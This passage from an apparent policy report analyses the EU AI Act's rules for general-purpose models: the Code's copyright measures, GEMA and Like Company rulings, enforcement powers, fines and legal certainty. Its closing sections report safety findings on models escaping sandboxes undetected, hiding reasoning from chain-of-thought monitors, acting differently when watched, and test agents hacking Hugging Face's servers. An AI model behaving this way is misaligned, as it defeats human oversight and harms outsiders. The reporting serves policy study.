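The complaints mechanism is the best of the three examples. Article 53(1)(c) does not mention complaints, and the mechanism handles allegations that a signatory has broken its commitments under the chapter rather than infringed copyright, so it helps enforce the Code more than the Act. Its defenders can answer that a policy for identifying opt-outs works better if rightsholders can report the ones a crawler missed. Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice* says the Code tightens the policy requirement by making signatories name who is responsible for the policy and set up a complaints mechanism.

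### Two measures that Ebers rejected

In Verfassungsblog, Martin Ebers singled out two copyright measures in the third draft. Measure I.2.4 committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data obtained from others came from a crawler that obeyed robots.txt. Measure I.2.5 committed them to reduce the risk that products built on their models would repeatedly generate infringing content, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Ebers found neither obligation in the AI Act. He added that the 2019 directive covers only a provider's liability for its own acts, known as primary liability, and not for infringements by others.

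The drafters dropped I.2.4, and the final text says only that the Code does not affect how copyright law applies to content scraped by third parties. This partly gives Ebers what he wanted, although his objection to I.2.4 was not especially strong. A developer that trains on a purchased dataset copies the works in it, so it needs the mining exception as much as a developer with its own crawler does. Checking how the seller collected the data is a natural way to "identify" opt-outs.

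The charge of overreach led to the measure's removal, but a signatory can still infringe copyright by training on data that someone else scraped in breach of an opt-out. The Code no longer suggests how to avoid this. Google Germany had called the equivalent duty in the second draft unclear and a source of liability, but the liability comes from copyright law.

Measure I.2.5 became Measure 1.4, with firmer wording. It is no longer limited to *repeated* infringement, and a commitment to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" replaced "reasonable efforts". The draft had exempted providers of open-source models from prohibiting infringing uses, but they must now warn users against such uses.

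The case against this measure depends on who is responsible when an output infringes copyright. Ebers is right that a provider's policy for its own compliance need not cover such outputs if the user alone is responsible, but if the provider is responsible too, preventing them is part of complying with copyright law. Ebers also looked for the obligation only in the AI Act and the 2019 directive, whereas Article 53(1)(c) refers to all EU copyright law, including the 2001 directive, which gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works.

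### Why rightsholders found the Code too weak

Creative organisations also argued that the third draft departed from the Act, but by requiring too little. MLex's *Draft of EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice threatens goals* reports their view that it undermined the Act's objectives, went against EU law and ignored the legislators' intention.

Critics of the draft had good reasons, because it repeatedly required only "reasonable" or "best" efforts, although the directive does not say that a developer may ignore an opt-out if it tried reasonably hard to find it. The final Code answers much of this criticism, but the deletion of I.2.4 opened a new gap. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* says the copyright section imposes stricter rules but lacks safeguards against the misuse of data from third parties. Developers exchange and reuse datasets widely,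 so a commitment that covers only a signatory's own crawlers misses much of the material.

Rightsholders also cannot easily check whether a signatory keeps its promises. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not commit them to doing so. They must publish information about their crawlers and how these treat opt-outs, and offer automatic notice of changes. This tells a publisher how to block a crawler in future but does not help if a model has already been trained on the publisher's archive.

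### What the courts have said about training

The first major ruling in the EU came from the Munich regional court in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court held that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). GEMA is a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. The court held OpenAI itself responsible and also treated the lyrics memorised inside the model as copies.

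If higher courts agree, Measure 1.4 spells out what providers must already do to avoid their own liability for infringing outputs. It might even demand too little, because it commits signatories only to stop a model from generating infringing text, while the third draft had also mentioned the risk that the model memorises protected text. A company that filters outputs but leaves the memorised text in the model would satisfy the Code and could still infringe copyright as the Munich court understood it.

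The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a Hungarian operator of news portals claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the operator's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Hungarian court referred four questions, two on training and two on the answers.

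On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court on the case, recommended that it decline the training questions. He found no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of press publications, the use covered by the publishers' special right. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless examined the issue in case the Court wants to answer. He considers that training involves reproducing protected works, but that the mining exception can cover it. In his view, the exception does not need a narrower reading to satisfy the "three-step test", an international rule that copyright exceptions must be limited to special cases and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm rightsholders.

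The Code's drafters based the whole copyright chapter on the assumption that developers may train on lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has opted out. If the Court held that the exception does not cover generative AI, a signatory could respect every opt-out and still need a licence for nearly everything it copied. Szpunar's opinion supports the drafters' assumption but does not bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the Court followed his main recommendation, its judgment would not address training.

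Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers, for which Gemini retrieves articles from the web in real time. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the two ways as giving answers that let readers skip the article and scraping past a paywall, while facts remain free to use. The Code's ban on circumventing paywalls is consistent with the second. Retrieval looks like the most legally vulnerable use of articles in this case, but the Commission's template does not require providers to disclose it in their summaries, because Article 53(1)(d) refers only to training.

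Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's central premise that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and says that no competition authority has found that they can. Opt-outs raise the same problem, because they protect only publishers that are in a position to use them. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers may hesitate to refuse Google's AI if it fears losing its place in search results. The Code's passage on search engines addresses this fear only through encouragement, which rightsholders could reasonably call far too weak.

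### Models trained outside the EU

Copyright law is territorial, so EU law does not normally govern copying that takes place in California. Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless says that every provider on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty, wherever it trained its model, so that no developer gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2024) calls this attempt to apply the duty outside the EU particularly controversial, and *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe's borders.

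The article requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and a developer could argue that training where that law does not apply complies with it. The recital contradicts this argument, but a recital cannot create a duty. In practice, the Code follows the recital, because its crawling commitments cover every model a signatory places on the EU market, with no exception for crawlers run from abroad.

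Google Germany objected to the second draft's extraterritorial reach, among other things, and this is one of the more serious legal arguments against the copyright chapter. The drafters took the idea from the legislators' own explanation of the Act, so if it is overreach, it originated with Parliament and the Council. A company that refuses to sign the Code would face the same dispute over Article 53.

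### Veale and Quintais on contradictions and omissions

The most thorough study of these duties is *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, which Michael Veale and João Pedro Quintais released in November 2025. They analyse the transparency and copyright provisions alongside the technical literature, related areas of law and recent cases, but do not cover the extra duties for models with systemic risk. They find contradictions and ambiguities within the Act, between the Act and other laws, and between the Act and the documents meant to explain it, including the Code and the Guidelines.

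They also find that the Act's scope may undermine its own goals by leaving loopholes for non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning. Under the rules, these loopholes could combine. A research group that gives a model away outside any commercial activity does not place it on the market, so it may not have to publish a summary of the model's training data. A company that then adapts the model with a modest amount of compute does not normally become a provider under the Guidelines. The public might therefore never learn what data was used to train a model that ends up in a commercial product.

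Veale and Quintais report "significant omissions and misstatements" in the Code, some of which may put a company that relies on it at risk of breaking the law. Their criticism is more damaging to the Commission than most of what industry has said. The parameter bands show how this risk can arise, whether or not a court would object to them, because a signatory that follows the form gives downstream companies less information than Annex XII lists.

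The copyright chapter carries a similar risk, and its recitals state that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Signatories must check that their policy fits each member state's version of the rules before they copy anything there. The drafters had little choice, since a voluntary code cannot change copyright law or bind the courts. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright, has since co-written *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), which urges the Court of Justice to be cautious in the *Like Company* case. The comment describes the case as a chance for the Court to define the scope and conditions of permitted AI training, so the chapter rests on law that is still unsettled.

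Lawyers soon noticed the lack of certainty. Two quoted by Pinsent Masons welcomed early guidance in principle but said the copyright chapter lacked the detail businesses had hoped to base decisions on. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) describes the transparency and safety chapters as easy to comply with and predicts that the new problems will come from copyright.

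Veale and Quintais therefore give strong evidence that the rules are uncertain, but hardly any that they are excessive. Fixing the omissions would make the Code longer, and closing the loopholes would extend the Act to more companies. Meta combined legal uncertainty and overreach in a single objection, but on documentation and copyright the evidence for uncertainty is much stronger, and most of the remedies would give companies more to read and do.

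## Investigations, fines and the need for clear rules

The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the Act grant these powers, and a company that misreads Chapter V now risks a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and, unlike the Code and the Guidelines, is binding. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

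### How an investigation proceeds

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through the AI Office. An investigation can begin with the Office's own monitoring, a complaint from a downstream company, a request from a national authority or an alert from the scientific panel. The table lists the main steps, based on Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
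|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documentation and further details | The further details must be necessary for assessing compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
| Measures | 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
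| Fine | 101 | Penalise the provider | Intent or negligence, and a chance to reply |

The Commission does not have to take every step. It can fine a provider that ignores a request for information, for example, without ever evaluating the model. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

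When the Commission evaluates a model, Article 92 allows it access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural regulation adds access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. These details specify a power that the Act already contains, and testing some safety properties requires more access than a chat window provides.

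Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must also consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, but it does not have to exclude those who did. A strict ban would rule out many of the people who know how to test these models.

Article 93 is oddly drafted. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Yet it can request the most severe measures, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, whenever they are necessary and appropriate.

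Article 94 gives providers some protection by applying the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. A provider could probably also challenge a requested measure in court without first defying it, because the Commission can fine providers that ignore such requests. This would be less risky than waiting for a fine to test the Commission's reading of the Act.

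### Emergency orders

The procedural regulation also gives the Commission a power that the Act does not clearly grant. Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the provider appears on a first look to have broken the law (a prima facie finding).

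The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures. For online platforms, legislators gave the Commission the power to order such measures in the laws themselves, in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act and Article 24 of the Digital Markets Act. An implementing act may not supplement the law it implements, so a provider that received an emergency order could ask the General Court to disregard Article 5(3) of the regulation.

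The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it request the restriction or withdrawal of a model, so the regulation only sets out how to do this in an emergency. A court might accept that, and the member states' committee gave the text a favourable opinion. But this binding provision is probably a better legal target for critics of overreach than the voluntary code they have concentrated on.

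### The size of a fine

Article 101 covers four kinds of intentional or negligent conduct: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information (or answering it incorrectly), refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a requested measure. The ceiling is:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% of annual worldwide turnover and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

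| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The formula is hardest on small developers. For fines concerning AI systems, Article 99(6) caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the *lower* of the percentage and the fixed amount, and the Omnibus extended most of that relief to somewhat larger firms. Neither rule applies to fines under Article 101. A start-up that provides a general-purpose model must rely on the principle of proportionality, which Article 101 requires the Commission to consider along with the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A €15 million fine on a company with a turnover of €20 million would very likely be disproportionate, but the Act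 sets no lower maximum for the company to plan around.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. That is tight for a dispute about how to evaluate a frontier model, although the provider can ask for more time. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole unredacted file.

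The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The provider can then challenge the fine in the General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. EU judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them instead of only checking whether the Commission acted lawfully.

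### Signatories and non-signatories

| | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | Promise of good-faith treatment | No promise |
| Supervision since then | Centred on whether they follow the Code | Centred on whether their own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and evaluations | Probably fewer | Probably more |
| Setting a fine | The Commission must take account of Code commitments | No Code commitments to count |
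| Changing course | May withdraw at any time | May sign at any time |

William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* argued in July 2025 that this treatment could create a "two-tier system". Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, whom Digital Watch names as the lawyers behind the argument, said that signatories had a year's shelter from scrutiny while non-signatories faced "immediate legal risk". They concluded that for many providers the Code might no longer be truly voluntary in practice. (Their article dates the end of the grace period to 2 August 2025, a year too early.)

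The claim of immediate risk was mostly wrong, because under Article 113 the Commission could not use its powers to investigate or fine anyone before 2 August 2026. Non-signatories had legal duties in the year before that date, but the Commission had no formal means of enforcing them.

The Commission would also struggle to fine anyone now for conduct that ended before 2 August 2026. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and the Court of Justice applied the underlying principle to competition fines in *Dansk Rørindustri*. A failure that continued after that date, such as a missing training summary, is different because the company was still breaking the law once fines were possible.

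The good-faith promise therefore gave signatories less protection than it seemed to. The European Commission's statements about it also differ. In one set of answers, the Commission said that the AI Office "will not reproach" signatories for violating the Act if they needed time to carry out all their commitments. In another, it said only that the Office would not "necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments.

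William Fry's argument about the burden of proof has held up better. The firm calls it "far from simple" for a company outside the Code to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission justifies its extra requests to such companies by saying it will know less about how they comply. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* summarises the position under the heading "The Code is King".

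The Commission's reason is partly fair, because a supervisor that has already received a detailed safety report has less to ask. But the Commission must use the extra questions to assess compliance, and it would misuse Article 91 if it sent them to punish a company for not signing.

Commitments under the Code may not help a signatory that faces a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A company that kept its commitments could ask for a lower fine, but one that broke them would find it harder to claim that it did not know what the supervisor expected.

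The Commission is reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both signed the Code. Meta has not signed and has continued to release models. The Commission also cannot impose a revised Code on existing signatories, because it must invite them to sign the new version. The Code is therefore voluntary in practice. A large company has the resources to refuse it, but a small one may sign mainly to avoid writing its own justification of how it complies with the Act.

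### Legal certainty in the case law

Meta objected to "legal uncertainties" in the Code. EU law has a test for when uncertainty makes a rule or a penalty unlawful. The Court of Justice treats legal certainty as a general principle that binds legislators as well as the Commission. In *Plantanol* (2009), a case about a biofuel tax exemption that was ended early, it held that rules with negative consequences for individuals must be clear, precise and predictable in their application.

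The Court is stricter about clarity when money or punishment is at stake. In *Netherlands v Commission* (1987), it said legal certainty matters all the more for rules with financial consequences, so that people know exactly what they owe. In *Könecke* (1984), a dispute over farm aid, it held that an authority needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis for any penalty, even one outside criminal law.

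*Könecke* is directly relevant to Article 101. Both that article and the procedural regulation mention a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows each day until a company complies, but neither expressly empowers the Commission to impose such payments on model providers. Any attempt to do so would therefore be open to challenge.

The Court is much more lenient about how duties are worded. It held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that the required clarity depends on a law's content, its field, and the number and status of the people it addresses. A law can be foreseeable enough even if a company needs legal advice to understand it. The Court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their business. In *Evonik Degussa* (2008), it used this reasoning to reject a chemical company's complaint that EU competition law gave the Commission too much freedom in setting fines.

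A rule can also be clear enough before any court has applied it to similar facts. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel but did not sell the cartel's products. No EU court had ruled on such a firm's liability at the time of its conduct. The Court upheld the fines because the firm could have foreseen, with advice if necessary, that its conduct was illegal.

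However, the Court held in *Schenker* (2013) that a company cannot escape a competition fine by showing that its lawyers had told it its conduct was lawful. Developers can reasonably find this harsh, since they are expected by law to consult lawyers but bear the risk that the advice is wrong.

### "State of the art" and "adequate" security

Based on these cases, the safety duties in Article 55 would probably survive a general legal challenge. They apply to a handful of companies that have large legal departments and more technical knowledge than the regulator. These companies also help establish the state of the art, because they develop many of the tests.

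Other EU laws use similar language. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security for personal data, taking the state of the art into account, and authorities have fined companies under it for years. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which followed a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice told national judges to assess the measures concretely, rather than treating the standard as too vague to apply. It also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The same approach would suit a theft of model weights.

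A general phrase can be clear in some cases and doubtful in others, as these hypothetical examples illustrate:

| Phrase in Article 55(1) | Fairly clear breach | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| "state of the art" | No adversarial testing at all | Not using a test that rivals adopted a month ago |
| "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Unencrypted weights on a server open to all staff | Defences that stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service |
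| "without undue delay" | Reporting a death a year after learning of the model's role | Reporting it after 12 days instead of 10 |
| "assess and mitigate" | Ignoring a known route to mass harm | A remaining risk that the provider accepts and the AI Office does not |

The principle of legal certainty and the requirement of intent or negligence would matter most in doubtful cases. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a GDPR case, the Court held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. If EU judges read Article 101 the same way, a provider that took a careful and defensible view of an unsettled phrase could argue that it was not negligent.

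Industry's best reply is that competition lawyers have decades of judgments to draw on and data protection lawyers have years of them, but there are no rulings yet on Article 55. Legal advice makes a general term foreseeable only if the adviser has something to work from. In its answers on the Guidelines, the European Commission says that they "provide legal certainty to providers", but also that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". Given the second statement, the first may do little to reassure a company whose model is close to a threshold.

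But this reply helps the case for the Code. If lawyers need material to interpret "adequate", the Code provides it by describing the attackers a company should expect. It also gives non-signatories a reference point, although it does not bind them. Removing detail from the Code would make a fine under Article 55 easier to challenge, and companies would find it harder to avoid one.

The case law also shows that Meta's complaint about uncertainty has limited legal force against the Code. The strict standard applies to rules on which an authority can base a penalty, and the Commission cannot fine a company merely for departing from the Code. Vagueness in the Act, however, could defeat a fine. It is most serious where companies cannot tell whether the Act applies to them at all, as when a research model escapes during testing. A company would have a much stronger objection to a fine in that case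 than to one for poor security on a released model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

As the law firm Cooley notes, the Digital Omnibus did not change the schedule for model providers' duties or the AI Office's enforcement powers.

| Subject | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Duties in Articles 53 and 55 | No change |
| Compute threshold of 10^25 | No change |
| Fines for model providers | No change in amount or starting date |
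| Codes of practice | No more approval by implementing act |
| Products built on a developer's own model | AI Office becomes the only supervisor, with exceptions |
| Sexual images without consent and child abuse material | New bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Four extra months for systems already on the market, until 2 December 2026 |

The most important change is that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems when the same company or group developed both the system and the model inside it. That covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Exceptions include some regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems supplied by banks or police. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the Office can carry out on-site and remote inspections and recover its costs when it establishes a breach. A frontier developer therefore deals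 mainly with one authority instead of regulators in 27 countries, but that authority has stronger powers.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators and mentions periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Those penalties are for breaches concerning AI *systems*. The Omnibus did not extend them to Chapter V, so the Commission can impose them for breaches involving a company's chatbot but not for breaches of the duties attached to the underlying model. A developer that sees only the 5% figure could overestimate its exposure.

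The new bans also apply to companies that do not set out to make abusive images. They cover a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. "Reasonable and adequate" is another general standard, and breaching it can bring a fine of up to 7% of turnover. But *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the law's explanatory part, shows how legislators can make such a standard easier to apply. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, from cleaning training data to filtering outputs, and explains when they are adequate. Article 55's cybersecurity requirement has no comparable guidance beyond a few examples in Recital 115.

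In the Omnibus, legislators conceded a serious problem with the rules for high-risk systems. Besides the late standards, Recital 40 cites delays in guidance and in setting up national authorities, and a risk that keeping the August 2026 date would raise costs significantly. Critics could treat the Omnibus as an admission that the AI Act was unworkable, but model providers already had a code and a supervisor.

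While amending the Act, legislators heard requests to pause the model rules but left them in place. That is only modest evidence that they thought the rules were clear, because the Omnibus was a targeted and hurried law. The reason they gave for postponing the high-risk rules, that companies had too little explanatory material, is more telling, because the main complaint against the Code is that it contains too much.

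## The case for binding oversight of frontier models

Most objections to the Code concern what the Act allows. Defenders of the rules tend to start with a different question: why the developer of a frontier model should answer to a public authority at all. Their argument has five premises:

- Developers know far more about their models than regulators, customers or the public do.
- A model can harm people who have no contract with its developer.
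- A developer that spends time and money on safety can lose ground to rivals that do not.
- Companies that build products on a model cannot inspect it.
- A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

If these premises are true, the market and goodwill will not make developers careful enough, and the remedy is a law that binds them all. Recent evidence supports some of the premises much better than others.

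### What developers tell the public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies publish about their models. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

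| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, which explains part of the fall. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

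Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, and how their models are used and what effects they have. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result comes from memorised answers.

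This is good evidence that the public knows little, but weaker evidence about the Act. The index covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), and their developers have since released much stronger ones. It also counts only public disclosure, whereas most of the information the Act requires goes to the AI Office, so a company could comply fully with the Act and still score badly.

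Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they published more about topics like usage policies. The Code was only months old at the time, so it probably explains little of the difference. Mistral signed the whole Code and still finished in the bottom group.

AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a newer review by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Two researchers went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to find out how 13 developers report on their models' use and effects after release. This work would be much easier for a regulator that can demand the same documents from every company.

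Developers may know more than outsiders and still draw the wrong conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI's role in AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey's size, questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic had all the relevant information, so the review supports the case for outside scrutiny as well as for disclosure.

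### Harm to outsiders, competition and dependent companies

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's security tests when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Liability law can make a developer pay for such damage, but only afterwards, and only if the victim can prove the cause and the developer can afford to pay. The damage from the worst harms the Act is meant to prevent would exceed any company's assets.

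A public authority that tests dangerous models can expose outsiders to some of the same risks as a developer. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken "sustained action against real people" (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them after tightening controls on internet access and introducing real-time monitoring. AISI has no commercial rivals, so competition cannot explain its mistake.

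The evidence that competition penalises careful companies is mixed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one, which fits the premise. Yet Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, a gap that would be surprising if competition forced every company into secrecy, although IBM is not competing to build the strongest model.

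Safeguards have also improved without a law requiring it. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies. Competition evidently allows companies to become more careful, but it does not make the least careful ones catch up. A common legal minimum would mainly affect the least careful companies.

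Companies that build on another company's model usually access it through an online interface, so they cannot examine its weights or training data. But customers with money to spend can sometimes get developers to disclose information without a law requiring it. Stanford CRFM reports that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. This helps a small firm less if it needs one of the strongest models, because few companies offer those and most of them disclose little.

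### Monitoring is becoming harder

Better evidence for oversight comes from the models' behaviour. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

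AISI had predicted this in May. In *Loss of Oversight*, which drew partly on 25 interviews with experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures:

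| Test | Earlier models | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problem solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to escape the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot detect reasoning the model does not write down. Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

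The 45% escape figure is less serious than it sounds, partly because it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. About 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (45% of the remaining 36%). AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor saw only the model's actions. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

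Article 55(1)(a) relies on evaluations, but even a diligent evaluation can underestimate the risk if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also acknowledged that their newer models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this to ordinary ways of improving models. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models'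 written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring them as they grow more capable. Reversing the trend alone could therefore be costly for a company.

These findings make outside checks more useful but also harder to carry out. A regulator uses much the same tools as a developer, and a legal power to demand a chain of thought is of little use if the chain leaves out the important reasoning. The free access to chains of thought that signatories promise independent evaluators may also be less useful in a few years.

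Opponents of binding rules can also point out that AISI learned all this without the power to compel anyone. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, but that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI's work shows that voluntary access can produce important knowledge, but also that the public may not learn whose model the findings concern. The newest model in the December tests escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, but AISI identifies it only by the code name DERWENT and has not disclosed who developed it.

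### Outside evaluators and control over what they publish

In autumn 2026, two leading developers brought evaluators into their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study this unpublished information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

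EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use its internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

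METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company would also want to withhold such evidence for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell which mattered more.

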